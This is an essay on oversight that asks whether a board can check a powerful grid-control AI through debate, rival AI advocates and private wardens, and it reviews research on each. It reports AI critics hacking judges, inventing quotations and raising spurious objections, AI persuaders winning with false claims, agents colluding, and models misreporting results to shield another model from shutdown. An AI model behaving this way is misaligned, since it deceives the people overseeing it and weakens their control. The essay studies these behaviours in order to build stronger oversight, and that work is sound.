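The critic also learned to hack the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers stopped this by penalising criticisms longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters. A word limit is a crude restraint, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

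In some runs, the critic was instructed that its first duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. A rival that the grid board paid for each rejection would have the same incentive, even if its contract required honesty.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critic undid much of the damage. In a separate test, they rewarded the critic for leading the normal judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned this slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, which suggests that getting a weaker judge to accept the truth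 takes a different skill from knowing it.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a worse result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking increased. They point out that Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training. A critic that rarely encounters a wrong solution has few real errors to report, so it can win regularly only by persuading the judge that good solutions are bad. The grid board's rival would be in that position if the system were usually right.

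It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many answers and criticisms and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting answers this way lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented the drop. Selecting the strongest criticisms made no measurable difference. But Kenton and colleagues found that critics that didn't learn alongside the solver gave no improvement. Arcadia's method can't show what a critic would learn over thousands of different questions, which may explain why the results differ.

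### Why the results differ

Debate helped most clearly when the judge lacked a fact that a debater could supply and the judge could trust. In the hidden-story experiments, a certified quotation could settle the question, and Rahman and colleagues report that people judging Khan's debates were up to 88% accurate. In Liu and colleagues' detective stories, both sides used the same facts but disagreed about what the facts meant, and people did little better than guessing.

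Checkable tasks are the other favourable case. An AI judge can run through a program or test a rule on a puzzle, so a critic only has to tell it where to look. If the judge can't or doesn't check, it has to decide whether to believe the critic, as it would with any other speaker.

Human and AI judges also differ in what they know beforehand. Most people in Carro and colleagues' study knew little about the topics, so they had plenty to learn, while the AI judges' training data probably included the relevant facts. People may still be easier to mislead with a polished argument. No experiment has compared people and AI systems across all these conditions.

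Finally, training changes the debaters. Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit of a critic is keeping a solver honest over thousands of rounds. A single debate with an untrained critic cannot show whether the critic would do this, or which tricks it would learn in that time. The debaters in Rahman's and Carro's studies had never practised on the participants, so the results may be too optimistic about an AI that has.

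### A board that cannot check the evidence

Like the judges in the hidden-story experiments, the grid board doesn't have the evidence, but nobody verifies the quotations it is given. It also can't test a claim about voltage stability the way an AI judge can test a program. It is therefore most like the judges who gained least, and the useful remedies are those that make it more like the other judges, for example by having someone verify quotations or test technical claims.

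An independent custodian of the fault logs could certify any entry that either side quotes. The board could also hire an engineer to check the rival's most important objection before the vote, since an untested objection rests only on the rival's word. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AI systems work together to reduce their dispute to a few simple points that a weak judge can verify. The board would then hear much less rhetoric, but it would have to trust the two systems to keep the important points.

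The board should also measure its own performance before it relies on debates. It could take 100 past proposals whose outcomes are known, have the system and its rival debate them, and count how many of the bad ones and how many of the good ones the board rejects. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar audit for AI judges. The proposals would have to be ones members don't remember, and neither debater should know that the vote is practice.

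Suppose the audit gives the figures from the COVID-19 debates, with the board rejecting 70% of bad proposals and 30% of good ones, and suppose the system is right nine times in ten. On routine repairs, the board would do better to follow the system. But wrongly approving a proposal to close the control room might do as much harm as twenty wrong refusals. If a wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm, always following the system would do an average of 2 units of harm per decision, and voting after a debate would do 0.87. Refusing every such proposal without a debate would do 0.90, so a debate would be barely better than a standing rule to keep the control room open.

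## What happens when one persuader is stronger than the other

The original form of AI debate needs two debaters of roughly equal strength, but a rival advocate, whether human or AI, would often argue less well than the grid system. The board would then have to judge an unequal debate.

### How persuasive AI has become

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured the gap in persuasiveness between AI and skilled people, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed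 for prizes of up to £1,000.

The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
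| AI held to human length and speed | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said in their place. After the coaching, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. Even the best individual was an estimated 4 points less persuasive than the average AI conversation.

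In the fourth study, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. Changing opinions and changing behaviour may still be different skills. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on attitudes and actions were uncorrelated, and that giving people information changed their attitudes but not their actions. A board vote is an action, but it resembles stating an opinion more than donating money does.

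An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found that a chatbot running the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. Those videos were finished advertisements, which may be more persuasive than a person typing replies.

### Volume, and limits on it

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinion.

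The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

A limit on length might therefore do more for a human rival than coaching would. Equal speaking time, which some courts use, would not be enough, because an AI can produce far more text in the same time. The board could instead allow each side 20 claims, require a source for each, and give the other side a week to check them. Developers have used word limits for a similar purpose when training AI critics.

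Limits also have drawbacks. A correct argument for closing the control room might need more than 20 claims, and a short case may leave out the one that matters. The board could let the rival and its engineers read the full application while the members hear the short version. Hackenburg and colleagues limited length and speed together, so we can't tell from their experiment which mattered more. The AI systems they used had no special training in brief persuasion, and a system with that training might choose its 12 claims much better.

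It is unclear how well these results apply to an experienced board. The listeners were paid survey participants talking to strangers, whereas board members would have dealt with the grid system for years and could ask for tests before voting. Knowledge seems to help only a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The effect may also persist in speech. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that AI also persuaded people in spoken conversations, though that test had only 24 participants.

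Time weakens the effect much more. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A board that votes on the day of the hearing would vote while the effect is near its strongest.

The AI and the debaters also never argued in front of the same listener. The results show how far each can move someone who hears no opposing argument, but a rival advocate's role is to provide one.

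### Whether opposing messages cancel

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this question with human-written arguments in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). A frame presents an issue in terms of one consideration, so a plan to limit a city's growth can be framed in terms of protecting open space or the cost of housing. Chong and Druckman first asked one group of people how persuasive various frames were, then showed other people different combinations of them.

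A frame counted as strong if people found it convincing, whether or not it was right. Two strong opposing frames tended to cancel out, leaving opinion near where it would have been without either. When a strong frame was set against a weak one, opinion tended to move towards the strong one, and repeating the weak one did little to change that. A weak frame could even push people towards the other side.

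The later study *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) found that when time separated the opposing messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one. The grid board should therefore hear both sides on the same day.

In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants with mainstream views who started and finished with the wrong answer became about 20% more confident after hearing one AI and about 10% more confident after hearing two opposing AIs. Opposition thus prevented some of the unjustified gain in confidence, but the two sides were equally skilled. The detective-story debates come closer to an unequal contest, because only one side used a trick and that side gained from it.

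Judges may become less accurate because of the gap in skill between the two sides, rather than the skill of either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier research in which judges became less accurate as a lone AI consultant became stronger. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the AI systems on both sides of a debate became more persuasive.

Tests on AI listeners suggest that a stronger persuader's advantage also depends on how well the listener can judge arguments and whether the listener already has an opinion. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave AI judges pairs of competing legal arguments. It proposes that the stronger argument can win only if the judge can tell it is stronger, and that a less able judge would find both about equally convincing. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*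 (2026), the strongest and weakest persuaders were only 6.3 percentage points apart when the listener had no opinion, but the persuader's strength mattered more when the listener had a view to give up. If people respond the same way, a weak rival should speak before the board has made up its mind.

### An illustration in log-odds

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what a weaker rival can do. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, so 50% becomes 0 and the effects of arguments on each side can be added or subtracted.

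Suppose the board thinks it equally likely that closing the control room is safe or unsafe. The delegate's case for closing it adds 2 to the log-odds that closure is safe, which raises the board's probability to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. The rival's case subtracts 1.2, which leaves log-odds of 0.8 and lowers the probability to 69%.

The rival has moved the board towards the truth if closure is unsafe, and away from it by the same amount if closure is safe. If the delegate has been right about 90% of such questions, 88% was close to the correct level of confidence and the rival has made the board too doubtful. If the delegate has been right about 65% of them, the rival has corrected most of the board's overconfidence.

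The rival may also change the board's belief without changing its vote. A board that approves anything more likely safe than not will close the room whether it is 88% or 69% confident that closing is safe. The vote changes only if the board requires confidence between those two figures. Such a requirement would make sense if wrongly closing the room did between about 2.2 and 7.4 times as much harm as wrongly keeping it open. If it did twenty times as much harm, the board should require more than 95% confidence, and would refuse to close the room even without a rival.

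Suppose the board must be at least 80% confident that closure is safe before approving it. The rival then blocks closure whether or not it is safe, so the shares of bad and good proposals it stops (c and f) are equal. Now suppose the rival's case is worth −1.2 when closure is unsafe but only −0.5 when closure is safe, because the rival then has less real evidence to present. The board's confidence that closure is safe will be 69% when it is unsafe and 82% when it is safe, so the board will make the right decision both times.

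In this second version, the rival is still weaker than the delegate, but it helps because its case is stronger when it is right. The board therefore needs to know whether being right makes a persuader more convincing.

### How much the truth helps

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions about science, logic and probability. Participants answered each question and rated their confidence, then discussed some of the questions with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. Participants could change their answers afterwards.

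When the AI disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 71% of the time if it was false. These figures exclude conversations in which the AI's record could have revealed whether it was right. True answers were more persuasive mainly when the participant was already confident. Jones and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 1 percentage point with participants who were 50% confident and 17 points with those who were 90% confident. Participants with the right answer were harder to mislead when they were confident, but the estimates suggest the AI would still mislead 60% of those who were 90% confident, compared with 82% of those who were 50% confident.

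This is a problem for the grid board, whose members have little reason to be confident in their own views on voltage stability. They might resist a false claim about last winter's power cuts, which they remember, but accept a false claim about what would happen if two large power stations failed together.

In the last experiment, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The figures for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%, so it was about as persuasive when arguing for a falsehood as humans were when arguing for the truth. GPT-5's 15-point advantage when arguing for the truth could be due to chance, as could the difference between that advantage and the humans' 32-point one.

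Some falsehoods are hard to defend. In the earlier experiments, GPT-4.5 had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubled every day would reach half its day-ten size on day five (the right answer is day nine). It gave up in 54% of those conversations. Across all the questions, the AI systems abandoned false answers in 8% of conversations and a true answer once in 1,467. But GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had removed the answers that were hardest to defend.

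*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters persuade better when the position they defend matches their own beliefs. This would favour an honest system over a lying one, but it would not help expose a system that is sincerely mistaken.

Jones and colleagues also varied the adviser's record. In one experiment, the AI gave four correct or four incorrect answers, then argued against something the participant was confidently right about. Participants who were told the correct answer after each conversation gave in 67% of the time if the AI had always been right before, and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which do not differ reliably.

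A rival could provide some of this feedback by checking the grid system's past claims and reporting the results, which would take less eloquence than winning an argument about the future. But the 67% result also shows a risk in relying on track records, because a good record made people more willing to abandon a correct answer for a false one.

### When the overseer falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well oversight works as the gap in ability between overseer and opponent grows. They had AI systems of different abilities play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving or escaping it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven.

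| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

These figures assume that the overseer can work in stages, checking a slightly stronger system that then checks a stronger one, and that each game uses the number of stages that works best for it. Debate looks much better than the other games, but a debate judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

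Debate was encouraging in one respect, because on the main set of questions more capable judges were more accurate and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues expected this because the two debaters work against each other. They did not test a strong debater against a weak one, which is the contest the grid board would face. The games are also simple, and the systems tried to deceive the overseer only because they had been instructed to.

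### A private warning instead of an argument

A weaker AI may be more useful if it doesn't have to win the argument. It could instead serve as a warden, an AI that watches a conversation and privately warns the user of manipulation. A warden cannot block anything and does not speak to the AI it is watching.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a warden with 120 people. Each person made four decisions with an AI adviser, which was honest in two and had a hidden goal in the other two, such as getting the person to choose the weaker job candidate. Half the participants had a warden, which ran on a weaker model than the adviser. Manipulative advisers achieved their goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. When the adviser was honest, the warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision.

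One decision was whether to present a bold or a safe business strategy to a board. The manipulator pushed the bold one even though the data suggested it might pay less. The warden reduced the manipulator's success in this decision by 38 points, and people with honest advisers also chose better. The reduction was 45 points for an investment decision and 39 for a request to access private files. It was only 19 points for the hiring decision, which could be due to chance.

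The warden raised false alarms in hiring because it often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it treated honest advice to seek the best average return as possible manipulation, which encouraged some people to be too cautious. When an honest adviser asked for access to a folder, people with a warden usually offered specific files instead, which may have been a sensible compromise.

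Warning probably takes less skill than arguing the other side. A rival who opposes closing the control room has to find the fault in the grid system's case and explain it better than the system defends its case. A warden may only have to notice that the system answered a question about blackouts with figures about costs, or that it keeps pressing for a decision today. The board member can then ask again or wait. The system also can't rebut the warning, because it doesn't see it.

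Simulations with AI systems in place of the human users support this explanation. Manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator, so even a weak warden provided most of the protection. But false alarms did more harm in the simulations, reducing honest advisers' success by 14.8 points.

A simple notice, which takes no intelligence to produce, can also weaken a persuader. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them cut its effect on their attitudes from about 13 points to 6.3. Telling them only that it was an AI made no difference. The grid board already knows that the system is trying to get its own authority renewed, so the board may have gained most of this benefit. A general notice also doesn't help people tell the system's true claims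 from its false ones.

If the results of the human warden study carried over to the grid board, a warden would raise c, the share of bad advice the board rejects, by 35 percentage points and f, the share of good advice it rejects, by 8.6. When the delegate gives good advice nine times in ten, the board would avoid 3.5 bad decisions in every 100 but lose 7.7 good ones. That is worthwhile if a bad approval does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate raised c by a similar amount but raised f more. The tasks were too different to show that wardens are better than debate, but the smaller rise in f is promising.

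The grid system may be harder to catch than the manipulators in this study, which had no practice at getting past a warden. It could mislead the board by leaving one test result out of a calm, courteous report. If it were honestly mistaken, there would be no manipulation to detect, and the board would still need a rival who understood the grid.

A warning also gives the board a reason to be careful but no information about what is true. That works for the control room decision, because the board can refuse and keep the room open for another year. Relying on a warning alone would be dangerous if the system asked for permission to shut down an overheating line within the hour.

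## How rival AI advocates could fail together or mislead

A rival or a warden helps the board only if it notices things the board would otherwise miss. AI systems trained on similar data may overlook the same things.

### Shared errors

Suppose the board has two AI checks on the grid system, and each misses 10% of its attempts at manipulation. If their misses are independent, both miss the same attempt 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ (0 for independent misses, 1 if they always miss the same attempts), both miss it with probability

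0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of errors. The second check then catches 45% of the errors the first missed, compared with 90% if their misses were independent.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more models agree than chance would explain. In the example, independent checks would both succeed or both fail 82% of the time, and the correlated checks 91% of the time. Since 91% is halfway from 82% to 100%, the correlated checks have a similarity of 0.5. Goel and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this measure to 130 models' answers to difficult multiple-choice questions, comparing models of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little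 of this, and the cause is still unclear.

AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test, and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. If the board let an AI judge its disputes, a judge that resembled the grid system might favour that system.

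Newer models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By a standard formula, n judges with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these three are equivalent to about 1.4.

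Choosing AI advocates from different companies may not help much. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models, the average correlation between top models from different developers was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the Gemini models. Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared an older Google model with one from the company Writer and found no publicly stated connection between them. On questions both got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

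The correlation may be higher still in forecasting, which is much of what the grid system does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of the correlation probably comes from the measure, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from other research.

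A weaker but different model might be a better second check than another top model. Hossain and colleagues also tested five small models, which were right only about 66% of the time, but whose errors correlated at just 0.07 with those of the top models. If these figures held for manipulation, a strong check that misses 10% of attempts and a weak one that misses 34% would miss the same attempt 4.4% of the time. Two strong checks with a correlation of 0.56 would do so 6% of the time. However, the weak check would probably raise more false alarms. A majority vote that included the small models was also slightly less accurate than a vote of the three best models.

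Models may also share fewer errors when one is assigned to attack the other's answer. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was a copy of the model it criticised, and it still helped capable judges. A copy can catch a calculation error, but probably not a false belief about voltage stability that both learned in training. The board needs engineers and physical tests to catch that kind of error. The audit of past proposals, suggested for debates, could also show how much two systems' errors overlap.

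### Whether rivals would collude

The rival and the delegate can share errors without cooperating. They could also collude, which means cooperating against the board's interests. The rival might gain more from colluding than from exposing the delegate, for instance if a scandal about one AI system would lead the board to stop using both.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes using many AI systems to answer questions and criticise one another's answers, and argues that designers can readily prevent them from colluding. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. Designers can make it harder by using many systems with different training and objectives, limiting communication to narrow channels and having the systems treat each question as a one-off. Collusion is also harder if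 a single defector can ruin it, as one honest critic might by pointing out a flaw that people can check. Designers already have practical reasons to build systems this way, since varied proposals and critics improve the answers. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later version of the argument, concludes that using several untrustworthy systems can improve safety.

Suppose each of ten critics has a 20% chance of reporting a dangerous flaw, whatever it could gain by keeping quiet. The chance that all ten keep quiet is about 11% if they act independently, but 80% if they are copies that always act alike. Drexler's argument therefore depends on real differences between the systems, and the research on shared errors is a reason to doubt that buying from several companies would provide them.

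A common objection is that systems far more capable than their overseers could cooperate in ways no designer had foreseen. Rewarding one system for exposing another makes them compete for that reward, but both may still prefer some outcomes that are bad for people. The objection shows that collusion is possible, not that it is likely, and it doesn't explain why a system would do better by cooperating with another AI than with the board. But a board with only one rival meets few of Drexler's conditions, because the two systems would face each other every year and read each other's submissions.

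Some recent experiments support the worry. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a team of AI agents a private channel while the team worked on a shared task. Most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude without being told to. Agents often planned to collude but then did not act on the plan, so an overseer would need to examine both messages and actions.

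The rival's report could also lead the board to dismiss the grid system. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to, for example by misreporting its results. A replication on five models, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. In four of the five, it found no significant difference between protecting an AI and protecting a human employee at risk of losing their job. This behaviour could make a rival's report too lenient, even though it doesn't seem to come from a special loyalty to other AI systems.

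A real incident also shows that a plan to keep AI systems apart can fail. In security tests that began in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Redwood Research, which investigated. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident does not test Drexler's claim about systems that differ, because 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same model, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

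People have long used rules to prevent collusion among companies. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) ask which of these rules could work for AI.

| Rule for people | Example | Possible version for AI | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Lower rewards, fewer permissions or exclusion | A developer can replace a banned model with a slightly altered one |
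| Leniency for the first to confess | MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the truck cartel | A reward for the first system to report collusion | Systems may make false reports that are hard to check |
| Monitoring | Regulators screen bids in electricity markets | Detailed logs and random audits | Similar behaviour may come from similar training |
| Market design | Sealed bids hide each offer from other bidders | Less contact between systems, and more variety among them | Limits on contact also obstruct useful cooperation |
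| Governance | Agencies rotate their staff | Different people run the systems and monitor them | People cannot review millions of decisions |

Some evidence supports two of these rules. Idowu and colleagues cite Keppo and colleagues (2025), who found that using more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models, as Drexler would expect. They also describe a simulation in which collusion between simple pricing programs almost disappeared as the penalty rose. Warnings seem to be less effective. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents they would be monitored generally reduced collusion only marginally. In one case, telling an agent that its thoughts would be monitored increased collusion.

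The grid board could adapt the leniency rule by offering the rival's developer a bonus for exposing the system. The bonus would have to be worth more than what the developer would lose by doing so. For example, £3 million would be too little if exposing the system would end a contract that earns the developer £1 million a year for ten years. Even a large enough bonus would motivate only the developer, which would still have to train the rival to look for flaws and report them.

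### Doubt where the delegate is right

A rival can also mislead the board by casting doubt on correct advice. False balance means presenting two sides as evenly matched when the evidence strongly favours one.

In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts took each side on economic and environmental questions. Some people also read a comment from one expert on each side. Although everyone saw the same numbers, those who read the comments were worse at telling the questions on which experts largely agreed from those on which experts were divided. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) found a similar effect with news articles about vaccines and autism. Readers who saw claims for and against a link were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think experts disagreed.

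Tobacco companies created this kind of doubt deliberately. From 1954 they paid for research and publicity suggesting it was still uncertain whether smoking caused cancer. One company wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." People who thought the question was open had a reason to put off acting, so the companies did not have to win the argument. Journalists trying to be fair contributed to doubt about climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) studied articles published in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it.

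A rival AI could do the same without inventing anything, by asking for another test each time the system passed one. In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, human judges were often wrong even though neither side could invent facts. A bad case may not sound weak. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, models' arguments against their own beliefs were less persuasive but were rated higher for quality, especially clarity and relevance.

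Hearing both sides equally does not always mislead people. In the COVID-19 debates by Rahman and colleagues, both sides had equal turns and access to reference sources, and judges became more accurate. This may be because the debaters could answer each other and the judges, unlike Koehler's readers, could ask questions.

One remedy is to state the weight of the evidence alongside the two cases, though Koehler's results suggest that numbers alone are not enough. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker (2017) had more success with advance warnings. They neutralised the effect of misleading material by first telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change or explaining the misleading technique they were about to see.

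Counting studies is not enough to weigh the evidence, especially if the delegate produced most of them. Suppose 38 of 40 studies find a new control setting safe, but all 38 are simulations based on the grid system's own model, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for correlated judges, they are worth about two independent studies. If the two studies that disagree are field tests by separate teams, the evidence is nearly even, and a summary that reported 38 studies against two would mislead the board in the system's favour.

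The board could also reward the rival for accuracy instead of for winning. It could ask the rival for the probability that a proposal is unsafe, then deduct a fraction of the rival's stake equal to the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, counting unsafe as 1 and safe as 0. A rival that thinks the probability is 10% can expect to lose 9% of its stake if it reports 10%, and 34% if it reports 60%. It therefore expects to lose least by reporting its true estimate, even when that means agreeing with the delegate.

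However, this payment gives the rival little reason to investigate proposals that look safe. Finding out the truth saves it 25% of the stake if it initially saw a 50% chance of danger, but only 1% if it saw a 1% chance. The board most needs somebody to look for unlikely but disastrous flaws, so it should set a much larger stake for decisions like closing the control room.

The board would also need to know the outcome, but if it keeps the control room open, it will never learn whether closing it would have caused a blackout. It could instead score the rival on questions it will later be able to answer, such as whether the backup controls will pass next month's test. Scoring the rival by what board members think afterwards would be a mistake, because in the AI debaters study, models also tended to prefer positions that suited the judge's outlook.

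### Who controls the rivals

These remedies could fail if the grid system's developer also supplies the rival, because one faulty update could affect both. Another company might want the contract for itself, or might depend on the board's continued faith in AI as much as the developer does. The board could ask engineers who work for neither company to choose the rival, and pay for it from a protected budget like the one suggested for a standing opposition. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the people who improve a system's performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion.

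If the board can switch off the rival at will, it can silence a critic it finds tiresome, but if nobody can, the board has a second AI system that it cannot dismiss. A reasonable compromise would let the board suspend the rival only after publishing its reasons and putting a replacement in place. The rival's developer might still be able to withdraw the model without asking anyone. The rival's computers should also have a separate power supply, because the grid system controls the main one.

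A board that cannot judge either system has partly exchanged dependence on the grid system for dependence on the rival. But it has much more control over the rival, which it can dismiss without risking a blackout. Knowing when to dismiss it is harder. Engineers could plant 20 known faults in the grid system's reports over a year and count how many the rival finds, so that board members could judge the rival without having to follow its arguments. Nakamura and colleagues warn that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so the planted faults would have to look like ordinary ones.

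The board would still depend on a small group of engineers who understand the grid well enough to plant those faults. If it closes the control room, new engineers may have nowhere to learn the work. Once the last of the current engineers retired, the board would have to ask one AI system to design the test for another.
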